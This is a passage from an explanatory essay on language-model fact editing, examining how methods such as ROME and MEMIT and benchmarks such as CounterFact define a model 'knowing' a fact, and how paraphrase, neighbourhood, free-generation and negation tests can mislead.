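# Knowing a Fact and Saying It: How Language-Model Editing Defines Knowledge by Behaviour

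## What it means to edit a fact, and why a definition of knowing is needed

Model editing changes a trained language model so that it treats one chosen statement as true and otherwise stays the same. Researchers do this to correct mistakes and to learn how a model stores facts, since someone who can change a single fact without changing anything else probably understands something about where it is stored.

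A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Given "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and if training went well, "Paris" gets one of the highest. The model computes these probabilities through a long series of arithmetic operations, which are determined by numbers called weights. GPT-2 XL, an older model common in editing research, has about 1.5 billion weights. Training adjusts them in small steps, over a great deal of text, to improve the model's predictions. The weights aren't labelled by fact, so an editor can't change the Eiffel Tower's location by overwriting a row in a table.

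Researchers write the fact they want to change as a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). An edit replaces the object and keeps the subject and relation. The researcher turns the new triple into a sentence and changes some of the model's weights until the model completes that sentence with the new object. In most experiments, the new triple is deliberately false.

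In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited two copies of GPT-2 XL in this way to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. They edited one copy with their own method, ROME, which changes weights in a middle layer. In the other, they changed the attention mechanism, which carries information between word positions, in a late layer. Both copies completed the edited sentence with "Rome", but they differed on other prompts. After "What is the Eiffel Tower?" the attention-edited copy described a symbol of France, while the ROME copy called it the symbol of Rome. After "The Eiffel Tower is right across from", the attention-edited copy continued with "the Eiffel Tower" and the ROME copy with St. Peter's Basilica.

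On the project's website, Meng and colleagues described the ROME copy as knowing the new fact and the other copy as merely saying it. They wrote that knowing differs from saying because "knowledge of a fact generalizes across contexts". Much of the later work on editing relies on some version of that claim, which needs a definition of knowing because without one nobody can tell a successful edit from a memorised string of words.

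### The fill-in-the-blank test

The contrast was partly a reaction to an older, much weaker standard. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) defined a model as knowing a fact triple if it can fill the gap in a sentence expressing it, such as "Dante was born in ___". They wrote one template by hand for each relation, inserted the subjects, and checked how highly the model ranked the correct word among roughly 21,000 candidates. Their best model was BERT-large, which Google had trained to restore hidden words in a text rather than to continue it. On about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, it ranked the correct word first 32.3% of the time, averaged over 41 relations.

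Petroni and colleagues recognized that this number could be too low or too high. For some relations a different template gave better results, so they argued that the test measures a lower bound on what a model knows. They compared this to a conventional database, which returns nothing if the user asks for "is-working-for" when the relation is named "works-for". They also warned that BERT might answer correctly just because it had learned which names tend to occur together. One of their baselines ignored the subject, always gave the most common object for the relation, and still scored 22% on the same facts. A later review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), described further faults. BERT's accuracy fell steeply when researchers added irrelevant statements or negation words to the prompts, and BERT could guess some answers from surface cues.

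The most damaging evidence against the lower-bound argument came from rewording prompts. The argument assumes that a model which answers correctly under one wording has the fact, and that an unlucky wording merely hides it. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether models gave the same answer to different wordings of a prompt. They compiled 328 templates for 38 relations, and experts checked that the templates for each relation were paraphrases of one another. They made the task easier by letting a model choose only among the possible objects for each relation. BERT-large correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but it chose Madagascar for "Adriaan Pauw is native to" and Luxembourg for "Adriaan Pauw is a ___-born person".

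How much BERT-large "knows" then depends on how many wordings have to come out right:

| Requirement | Share of facts BERT-large gets right |
|---|---|
| At least one wording | 65.7% |
| The one standard wording | 48.1% |
| Every wording | 29.5% |

In the case of Pauw, nothing in the model's behaviour shows that Amsterdam is its real answer and Madagascar a slip. The researcher picks Amsterdam because they already know where Pauw was born. This is a problem for the defence that the top row is simply a better estimate of the lower bound. It also seems to me a good reason to stop counting isolated correct answers, as the field largely did.

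A model can also give the same answer to every wording of a question and still be wrong. Elazar and colleagues' baseline, which always gives the most common object, is perfectly consistent but right only 23.1% of the time. BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under three different wordings. When the researchers trained a smaller BERT for consistency without the ordinary language training that normally ran alongside, its consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8% while its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. The stricter test therefore requires an answer that is both correct and the same across wordings. For an edited model, the new object counts as correct, whether or not it is true.

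### Operational definitions

Both tests amount to operational definitions, which define a term by the procedure for testing whether it applies. Mineralogists, for example, can define one mineral as harder than another if it scratches it. Two mineralogists who disagree about the nature of hardness can then still agree on the result of the test. The drawback is that, strictly speaking, changing the procedure changes what the term means.

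Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give a recent and unusually explicit example. For each fact *f* they write a set *Q_f* of four questions. Two ask for the object and two run in reverse and ask for the subject, each in two phrasings. The model answers every question eight times, and *g(q)* is the share of correct answers among those that a grader can mark as right or wrong. The model knows *f* if

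∀ *q* ∈ *Q_f*: *g(q)* > 0.5,

that is, if it gets every one of the four questions right more than half the time. Alongside this they define a weaker notion, encoding. Here they give the model the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer would appear, and prompt it for the answer in two ways. The model encodes the fact if it succeeds on at least one of the two:

∃ *q* ∈ *E_f*: *g(q)* > 0.5.

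The gap between "every" and "at least one" is large. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts in the benchmark but could not recall 25–33% of them when answering without intermediate reasoning.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) sets a far lower bar. There, a model has "latent knowledge" of a biomedical term if at least one of 50 sampled answers gives the term's correct identifier, so a model that is wrong 49 times out of 50 qualifies. This doesn't contradict Calderon and colleagues, because the two definitions use the same word for different things.

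Using the same word, "know", for two standards does cause trouble within a single study. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared philosophical definitions of knowledge with the practice of language-model research, and noticed that researchers usually apply two standards in editing papers. They count a model as knowing a fact before the edit if it predicts the fact correctly, but they also test paraphrases when deciding whether the edit worked. The evidence that an unedited model "knows" the tower is in Paris can therefore be too weak to show that the edited model "knows" it is in Rome.

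An edited model can also know a fact by one definition and not by another. Meng and colleagues report that ROME edits a fact in one direction only, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. One edit can pass their measure of generalisation because the rewordings it uses keep the subject first. Calderon and colleagues include reverse questions, so by their definition the edited model would probably not know the fact.

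### Identity, evidence or a label

When researchers connect knowing with generalising, they may be making any of three claims, and the literature tends to slide between them.

On the identity reading, generalising *is* knowing, in the way that water is H₂O. A single counterexample would refute this, either something that generalises without knowing or something that knows without generalising. One possible counterexample is the tip-of-the-tongue state, to which Calderon and colleagues compare their models' recall failures. A person in this state cannot produce a name at first but then, with effort, does, and most people would say that the person knew it all along. A defender can reply that the person would pass a longer test with more prompts and more time. That reply is reasonable once or twice, but if the defender redraws the test after every counterexample, nothing could refute the identity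 claim.

The evidence reading is more modest. Knowing is one thing, generalising is another, and the second is a sign of the first. *KScope* (2025), a framework for classifying what a model knows, works in this spirit: it treats the underlying state of knowledge as unobservable and estimates it from repeated answers to paraphrases of a question. Isolated counterexamples do not refute a claim of this kind, any more than a false positive refutes a medical test. What matters is the ratio

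P(pass | knows) / P(pass | does not know).

A pass is good evidence of knowing if the ratio is well above 1, but carries almost no information if the ratio is close to 1. Showing that the ratio is close to 1 would refute the reading. Estimating the ratio requires some models for which we have already established, by other means, whether they know the fact, and there is no agreed way to establish this. The ratio can also shift when a training method aims directly at agreement between wordings, as Elazar and colleagues' did, because a model can then more easily produce agreement without having whatever agreement was supposed to indicate.

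"Knows" may instead be just a label for "gives the right answer across these prompts". A stipulated definition like this cannot be false, but it can be useless if it groups together models that behave differently in every other respect, and it can mislead readers into drawing conclusions that only hold for knowing in the ordinary sense. For example, someone told that a model knows the tower is in Rome may expect it to plan a trip accordingly, or to stand by the claim when a user objects, but neither follows from the label. Calderon and colleagues introduce their definition with "We say that", which is the language of stipulation, but they add that it captures an intuition about what factual knowledge should be like. That claim can be wrong, because its truth depends on how people already use the word.

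The sentence on the ROME website does not fit neatly under any of these headings. Read strictly, "knowledge of a fact generalizes" implies that a model which fails to generalise does not know the fact. It leaves open whether a model which does generalise knows it, just as "dogs have four legs" leaves open whether a four-legged animal is a dog. Yet Meng and colleagues need to infer knowledge from generalisation to credit ROME with changing what the model knows. Elsewhere on the page they call generalisation and specificity (the edit leaves other facts alone) two "hallmarks of knowledge", which sounds like evidence. They then explain generalisation as a fact's being known robustly across wordings and contexts, which comes close to making it part of the definition of knowledge.

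The paper's wording seems to have become more careful with revision. The first version, from February 2022, had "Factual Knowledge" in its title where the final one has "Factual Associations". An appendix in an early version, headed "Knowing vs. Saying Details", presents the comparison of the two edited copies as a test of the idea that the middle-layer modules correspond to knowing, while the late attention modules "learn to say". In the final version, the same comparison appears under the heading "Are Attention Weight Interventions Effective?", with the same Eiffel Tower examples, but the contrast is now between "factual recall" and predicting a specific word sequence. The final text still refers to knowledge in several places, and the website kept the old slogan beneath the new title. "Association" is the safer word, because a writer who uses it claims only that the network links a subject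 to an object and leaves open whether anything in the network knows the fact.

### Two questions for any test

A proposed test of knowing can go wrong if something can pass it without knowing the fact, or can know the fact and still fail. The first version of the ROME paper already touched on both problems, noting that reciting a fact is not enough for knowing it and that one can know a fact without saying it.

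The fill-in-the-blank test can pass a model that doesn't know a fact and fail one that does. A program that returns the most common object for each relation passes for about a fifth of the facts, and a clumsy template can fail a model that would have answered a better one correctly. Requiring the right answer under every wording makes the first error rarer but the second more common, because each extra question is another chance to fail for an incidental reason. Calderon and colleagues found that models had particular difficulty producing answers to reverse questions, but were no worse at picking those answers from a list. Such a model may know the fact but be unable to retrieve it, or it may not quite know it. The four-question definition settles this by stipulation.

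How much such a case matters depends on how generalisation is taken to relate to knowing. If the two are supposed to be the same thing, one clear instance of either error is enough to reject the test being used. If generalisation is only evidence of knowing, it matters how often the errors occur. If "knows" has merely been stipulated to mean passing the test, any number of errors is acceptable, provided that nobody later takes the word to mean more than the test measured.

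## Testing reworded questions and neighbouring facts

Meng and colleagues argued that ROME changes what a model knows because its edits still held when prompts were reworded and mostly didn't affect the model's answers about similar subjects. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how the edit works, because a method's design can make one kind of test easy to pass.

### How ROME writes a fact into a layer

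GPT-2 XL splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors pass through 48 layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens, but not later ones, to a token's vector. A small network called an MLP then adds something it computes from that token's vector alone.

An MLP turns the token's vector into another vector, *k*, then multiplies *k* by a weight matrix, *W*. Meng and colleagues treat this multiplication as a lookup in a key-value store, with *k* as the key and *Wk* as the value. On this view, *W* holds the association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris if the key for the Eiffel Tower returns a value that leads later layers to "Paris". The researchers also assume that training has made *W* the least-squares fit to all the key-value pairs it stores, which lets them calculate how to add a new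 pair while disturbing the others as little as possible.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) first computes the key. It runs the subject through the model after various short snippets of random text, reads *k* at the subject's last token in layer 18, and averages these values to get *k*\*. For the Eiffel Tower, that token is the end of "Tower". The snippets make *k*\* less sensitive to the text before the name. Without them, ROME's overall score on the benchmark described below drops from 89.2 to 86.1.

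Next, before changing any weights, ROME searches for a value vector *v*\* that would make the model complete the edit prompt with "Rome" if the MLP output that vector at that token. The search also penalises changes in what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

The last step changes *W* so that *k*\* returns *v*\*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

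Here Ŵ is the new matrix. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are ordinary keys, so it shows which directions keys usually point in. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys computed on Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The numerator of Λ is the difference between the target value and the value that *W* currently returns, and the denominator is a single number that scales it. A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector. Such a matrix has rank one, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

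Applying Ŵ to an arbitrary key *k* shows what the edit does to everything else:

Ŵk = Wk + s(k)(v\* − Wk\*), where s(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The layer returns exactly *v*\* for *k*\*, where *s* is 1, and roughly what it did before for any key with *s* near 0. A good edit needs *s* near 1 whenever the text mentions the Eiffel Tower and near 0 when it mentions the Louvre, so results on both rewordings and neighbours depend heavily on *s*.

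*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, reproduces an earlier finding that a single ROME edit can wreck a model if the subject is one token long and opens the prompt. In the case it examines, the denominator in the update formula and the size of the weight change are both three orders of magnitude outside their normal ranges.

### The CounterFact scores

Before ROME, researchers often tested edits on zsRE, a set of factual questions that checks each edit against one unrelated fact picked at random. This check was insensitive, as GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% on the unrelated facts before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after edits by seven methods. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, which tests facts about subjects similar to the edited one, where they thought damage was most likely.

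CounterFact has 21,919 records, each containing a false fact to edit into a model. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Its edit prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and it includes two rewordings, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". It also includes ten prompts about other organisations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. The model should still place these in Ankara after the edit.

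Write o\* for the new object (Glasgow), oᶜ for the original one (Ankara), and P for the probability that the edited model gives an object after a particular prompt. Each score is the percentage of prompts that pass:

| Score | Prompts | A prompt passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (ES) | The edit prompt | P(o\*) > P(oᶜ) |
| Paraphrase (PS) | Rewordings of it | P(o\*) > P(oᶜ) |
| Neighbourhood (NS) | Other subjects that share oᶜ | P(oᶜ) > P(o\*) |

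The overall score S is the harmonic mean of the three. For ROME on GPT-2 XL,

S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS) = 3 / (1/100 + 1/96.4 + 1/75.4) = 3 / 0.03364 ≈ 89.2.

A harmonic mean punishes a single bad result much more than an ordinary average does, which matters for some of the other methods Meng and colleagues tested. These results date from 2022 and describe a model that was already old then, so their interest now lies in the contrasts between rows:

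| GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND-CF | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Constrained fine-tuning trains one layer on the edit sentence and limits how far each weight can move. It gets the edit prompt right almost every time but fails on more than half of the rewordings. Someone who looked only at efficacy, the success rate on the edit prompt, would rate it as highly as ROME.

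MEND-CF uses a second network, trained on CounterFact examples, to predict the weight change. Its paraphrase score is slightly better than ROME's, but the edited model also gives the new object a higher probability than the correct one for nearly every neighbour. An ordinary average of its scores would still be 67.5, which is too high for a method that changes so many neighbouring facts, while the harmonic mean is 14.9.

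The unedited row gives the baseline for the neighbourhood column. Before editing, GPT-2 XL assigned the higher probability to the right object for only 78.1% of neighbours, so ROME lowered the score by 2.7 points.

It isn't obvious that a model's answers about neighbouring landmarks should affect whether we say it knows where the Eiffel Tower is. A person who hears that the tower has moved to Rome, and wrongly concludes that the Louvre moved too, is mistaken about the Louvre but has still learned the new fact about the tower. But a person who answers "Rome" for every landmark hasn't shown any knowledge of the tower in particular. So a neighbourhood score of 5.5 undermines the claim that the model has learned the edited fact, whereas a drop of 2.7 points suggests only that the edit had minor side effects. The harmonic mean can't distinguish these cases because it combines a condition on knowing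 and a measure of side effects in one number.

### An edit that recites

For the comparison behind the slogan about knowing and saying, Meng and colleagues used a different edit. They applied constrained fine-tuning to the attention weights in layer 33, a late layer near where they had measured attention contributing most to the final prediction. They capped the change in each weight at 0.001 so that the edit wouldn't appear to generalise just because the model was producing the new object for unrelated prompts too. On the project website, they summarise the result as fair efficacy and specificity with a complete failure to generalise.

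This is the kind of case the paraphrase test exists to catch. It is weaker evidence about where knowledge sits in the network, because the two edits differ in method as well as in place. Constrained fine-tuning generalised poorly in an MLP layer too, as its 48.7 shows. (Whether locating a fact helps anyone edit it is a further question, which needs evidence from inside the model.)

### What a pass can hide

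All three scores compare the probabilities of only two answers. Suppose an edited model gives "Rome" a probability of 2%, "Paris" 1% and "France" 40%. It passes, although its most likely answer is "France".

Meng and colleagues also reported the average margin between the two objects' probabilities, which shows how far this worry applies. With ROME, the new object led by 97.9 percentage points on the edit prompt and 62.7 on rewordings, so the model usually gave it a high probability. With the standard version of MEND, the new object was more probable on 65.4% of rewordings, but its average lead was only 12.2 points. On neighbouring facts, the correct object led by only 5.0 points before any edit and 4.2 after ROME. Many neighbourhood tests therefore probably compare two objects with small probabilities, neither of which is the model's actual answer.

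Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, compared how a model ranks two answers with what it writes. They altered values in real passages of eviction law and trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the altered text. With ordinary fine-tuning, the new value outranked the old one in 91% of cases. When the model continued the same prompts freely, the new value appeared in about 5% of continuations and the old value in about 10%. With their improved training method, the new value outranked the old one in 95% of cases and appeared in 19–20% of continuations. Most continuations contained neither value.

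These figures come from fine-tuning on legal text, so they don't measure the gap for ROME. They do show that a model can rank the new value above the old one in nearly every comparison and still write the old one more often.

One possible defence is that such a model knows the value but has trouble expressing it. Heimann and Jacob tested a version of this idea on a related set of housing-law questions, where the model also had to cite the statute. Forcing it to produce a well-formed citation didn't help (0.560, against 0.580 without the constraint), and they concluded that the model lacked knowledge rather than a way to express it. That seems plausible, though forcing the right format rules out only one way expression might fail.

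The CounterFact scores also don't measure whether an edit changes other facts about the edited subject. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the racing game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model wrote that Microsoft had used *Sonic Drift 2* for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. The model kept the new developer but no longer described the subject as a game, which Meng and colleagues call "essence drift". Neighbourhood prompts can't detect this because they are all about other subjects.

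### Borrowed generalisation

The way ROME computes its key raises a further doubt about the paraphrase score. "Gazi University is headquartered in" and "Gazi University has its main office in" begin with the same words, and information flows only forwards, so the key at "University" is identical in both. The edited layer therefore returns the same value at that token. The sentences differ only at later tokens, where the edit should have little direct effect. Treating them as the same question depends on the network's existing ability to process English, which ROME didn't have to supply.

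The key changes when other words precede the subject, as in "The headquarters of Gazi University". ROME therefore averages the key over random snippets of text placed before the subject.

The edited model may still know the fact. A person who learns that the tower has moved also relies on English they already knew, and this doesn't count against their knowledge. Learning a fact usually means connecting it to existing abilities, and an edit that does this achieves something the late-attention edit did not.

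We would expect a high paraphrase score from any edit that replaces what the subject's name passes to the rest of the network, even if nothing else that depends on the tower's location has changed. In the terms used earlier, P(pass | does not know) may be fairly high for this family of methods, so a pass may be only modest evidence that the model knows the new fact. The same mechanism explains why ROME's edits work in only one direction. A question that mentions Rome but not the Eiffel Tower never produces the tower's key, so the new value is not retrieved.

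### Feeding in the answer

Another problem arises when the answer is longer than "Rome" and runs to several tokens. Many evaluations then use teacher forcing, a technique from training in which the model predicts each token of the correct answer after seeing the correct tokens before it. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model predicts "Conrad" after being given "Wilhelm", even if it would have begun with a different name.

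For a prompt *x* and a correct answer with tokens t₁ to t_L, the usual score is the share of tokens the model ranks first:

(1/L) Σⱼ 1[argmaxᵥ P(v | x, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁) = tⱼ],

where *v* ranges over the vocabulary and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In free generation, the model's own earlier tokens take the place of t₁ to tⱼ₋₁, so an early mistake can ruin the rest. For a one-token answer the two scores are identical.

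Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, show that scores from the fed-in version depend little on whether the model would give the answer itself. They gave an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of the zsRE questions that researchers use to measure specificity, and had another model judge whether its free answers agreed with the dataset. Only about 33% did. With the dataset's answer fed in, the model scored 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest, where its own answer was different.

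Token averages aren't quite pass rates, but a measure that comes out nearly the same whether or not the model's answer matches is close to uninformative. The results are so similar partly because the first words of many answers make the rest easy to predict. After "Massachusetts", a model may well predict "Institute of Technology" regardless of the question.

Liu and colleagues propose measuring specificity by comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit, without a reference answer. This suits the purpose better, since specificity is meant to measure what the edit changed. It also makes clear that specificity doesn't measure knowledge in the ordinary sense, because a model that kept all its old errors would get a perfect score.

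In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the edited models answered 38.5% correctly on average, compared with about 96% under the usual evaluation.

It would be easy to blame teacher forcing for the whole difference, but Yang and colleagues had changed four things at once. They then separated the changes on a sample of 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8b. For ROME, in a corrected version called R-ROME, the effects were as follows:

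| Change, with the other settings fixed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 0.985 | 0.930 |
| Stop feeding in the answer | 0.985 | 0.967 |
| Have a language model judge the answer instead of counting matching tokens | 0.967 | 0.954 |
| Let the edited model decide when to stop writing | 0.954 | 0.478 |

Removing teacher forcing changed scores by less than two points here. When the prompt also contained instructions, removing it lowered ROME's score from 0.930 to 0.851 and that of WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory, from 0.838 to 0.592. But scores fell by far the most when the output was no longer cut off at the length of the correct answer.

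Whether that fall counts against knowing depends on what the model writes after its answer. One edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. That looks like a failure to stop, and a person who repeated themselves this way could still know who won the prize. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, began correctly with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The continuation contradicts the answer, so the first two words are poor evidence that the model had the fact. The 0.478 figure includes both kinds of failure. It seems a fair estimate of how useful the edited model would be, but it probably underestimates what the model knows.

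Yang and colleagues' results on CounterFact suggest that the two-answer comparison raised ROME's scores on reworded questions more than teacher forcing did. When the model had to rank the new object's tokens above everything else in its vocabulary, ROME scored only 0.422 on Llama-3-8b, even with teacher forcing. Under all four stricter settings it scored slightly higher, at 0.491. The 96.4 from 2022 was measured on a different model, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But Meng and colleagues found an even higher paraphrase score, 99.1, on the larger GPT-J, so it is hard to attribute the difference to model size alone.

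### Free writing in 2026

More recent work finds similar gaps, particularly after many edits. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, applied long series of edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the AlphaEdit editing method, accuracy on the edit prompts of one dataset was 0.912 with the answer fed in but 0.604 in free generation. On the rewordings in zsRE, it was 0.820 with the answer fed in, compared with 0.451 in free generation.

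Scores didn't fall with every method. On the first dataset's rewordings, AlphaEdit rose from 0.497 to 0.514, and Jung and colleagues' new method fell only from 0.806 to 0.800. Their method trains the model on the edits alongside general examples of better and worse responses, to keep its ordinary writing intact. So some of the gap seems to arise because particular editing methods damage the model's writing, and better methods can reduce it.

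*KLOD* (2026) reports free-generation results for 500 CounterFact cases after 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct. Four of the set-ups it compares gave the new answer at least 99.6% of the time on the edit prompt, but only 48% to 62% on rewordings. The paper also reports that its main conclusions, about how methods compare, hold under either kind of scoring. A flawed score can still rank methods correctly, but it is much less suitable for establishing that a particular model knows a particular fact.

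Evaluations have only partly moved to unrestricted generation. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) still defines the CounterFact scores by comparing two probabilities. *HoReN* (2026) lets the model generate its own text but fixes the output to the length of the correct answer, the restriction that mattered most in Yang and colleagues' experiment. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) takes all three scores from generated text and also checks whether the old answer still appears, but it too limits the length.

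Free-text answers are also hard to score. Exact matching can reject a correct answer because of a synonym or a difference in formatting, as *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out. In Liu and colleagues' test, a strict match on every token succeeded only 0.5% of the time, even where the unedited model's answers agreed with the dataset.

The widest gaps come from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested edits on models that take both images and text. One edit was meant to make a model identify a photograph of the central library of UNAM, a Mexican university, as Brasenose College, Oxford. The model scored almost perfectly when the test fed in the answer, but when it wrote freely, it identified the library correctly in its reasoning and rejected the edit.

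When Huang and colleagues replaced fed-in accuracy with a measure they call Grounded Success, scores on a reasoning model fell by 5.5 to 99 percentage points, depending on the method. On a standard model, the drop stayed under 23 points.

Grounded Success requires the model to give the correct answer in free text and to base that answer on the edited fact in its written reasoning. Three of the editing methods left the reasoning model unable to produce its usual reasoning format, so some of the failures are better evidence of broken output than of rejected facts. The requirement is also a strange one for knowledge, because people who know what a building is usually just name it, and a model that did the same after an edit would score zero.

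## Testing negation, true-or-false questions and misleading context

Under the usual scoring, an edited model never loses marks for giving the new object too readily when a question is about the edited subject. The new object is the right answer to the edit prompt and all its rewordings, and the neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects. A model that produced "Rome" after every mention of the Eiffel Tower would therefore get full marks.

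In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that such a model would fail. Some add "not", which makes the new object the wrong answer. Others ask whether the new fact is true or false, so the model has to answer "true" instead of naming the object. The researchers tested nine recent editing methods, all of which, like ROME, change a layer's output at the end of the subject's name. They applied 2,000 edits from each of four datasets to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

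### Adding "not"

One CounterFact record changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Liu and colleagues tested edits like this one in two opposite versions, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". After each version, they had the model complete both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

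"English" is the right completion if the edit and the question match, and the wrong one if only one of them contains "not". The table shows how often (in %) Llama-3-8B gave the target word after edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers:

| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
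| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

On Multi-CounterFact, the model still gave the target in 69.4% of cases when the question contained "not" and the edit didn't. The other eight methods ranged from 66.9% to 76.7%. The last column shows an even stranger result, in which edits containing "not" made the model give the target 81.5% of the time. An edit stating that Darrieux's mother language is *not* English gives the model no reason to stop answering "French".

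Wiki-CounterFact is an exception. When only the question contained "not", the edited Llama gave the target 6.2% of the time, and none of the nine methods exceeded 8.2% on Llama or 14.8% on Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues write that every method collapses on every dataset, which overstates these results.

They also scored the same questions by comparing the probabilities of the two objects, as the original CounterFact scores do, and on that measure the exception almost disappears. After "is not", the edited Llama gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 80.3% of Wiki-CounterFact cases. This is compatible with the 6.2% figure, because the model probably wrote something other than either object most of the time. The 6.2% is the better guide to what the model asserts, and the model seldom asserted the contradiction on this dataset.

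### The words between subject and object

Liu and colleagues argue that these edits link the subject's name directly to the object word, and that the words in between hardly matter. They compare this to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to a picture of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon.

The diagnosis is plausible given how the methods work. The vector at "Darrieux" is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not", just as it is the same for rewordings that begin with the same words. Any difference in the answer has to come from how the rest of the network handles "not".

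This doesn't yet show that the edit is defective, because an unedited model that has learned she spoke French also has the same vector at "Darrieux" for both questions. The difference may be in what the new value contains. The search for that value rewards anything that makes the model write "English" after the edit prompt. A value that only makes the word "English" more likely can do this just as well as one that represents English as her mother tongue.

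### Unedited models and "not"

Liu and colleagues report no results for unedited models on the negated questions, so it's hard to tell how much of the 69.4% comes from the edits. An unedited model might well write "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", which would be correct. People mostly deny things that somebody might have believed, so sentences like this often end with a plausible wrong answer.

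The nearest thing to a control is *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested six unedited models on 648 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in a negation; one negated prompt was "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model passed a prompt if, of two candidate answers, it gave the correct one the higher probability. Llama-3.1-8B passed 95.2% of the positive prompts but only 50.5% of the negated ones, and Qwen2.5 passed 93.5% and 57.6%. One observed completion was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird."

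So a wrong answer to a negated question doesn't by itself show that a model doesn't know a fact, unless we also say that these models don't know that birds fly. Edited facts still look worse. When Liu and colleagues compared probabilities on Multi-CounterFact, the MEMIT-edited Llama ranked the new object above the old one in 91.4% of negated questions. By comparison, Llama-3.1 ranked the wrong answer higher in 49.5% of Zhou and colleagues' negated prompts. The gap is only suggestive because the models and prompts differ, but it is in the direction the diagnosis predicts.

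Zhou and colleagues also checked whether adding the negation moved the two probabilities in the right direction, even if not far enough to change their order. For Llama-3.1 it did so 97.4% of the time. They traced many of the wrong answers to attention in later layers, which promotes words that commonly go with the words in the prompt. Blocking that attention raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. Measuring how the probabilities move would be a fairer test of an edit. If "not" shifted them much less for edited facts than for ordinary facts about similar subjects, that would be good evidence of a fault in the edits.

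### True or false

True-or-false questions avoid the problem with "not". Liu and colleagues instructed the edited models to act as strict fact-checkers and judge statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" in one word. After MEMIT edits from Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new object 93.4% of the time but called the new fact true only 37.3% of the time. Llama-3-8B did better, at 98.2% and 64.6%.

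Someone who says English is Darrieux's mother tongue and then denies it has contradicted themselves, and we would hesitate to say they know either answer. But the scoring has two weaknesses, which bias the results in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, since these show nothing about the edit, but kept statements that it called true before and rejected afterwards. This lowers the score because it removes passes while keeping failures.

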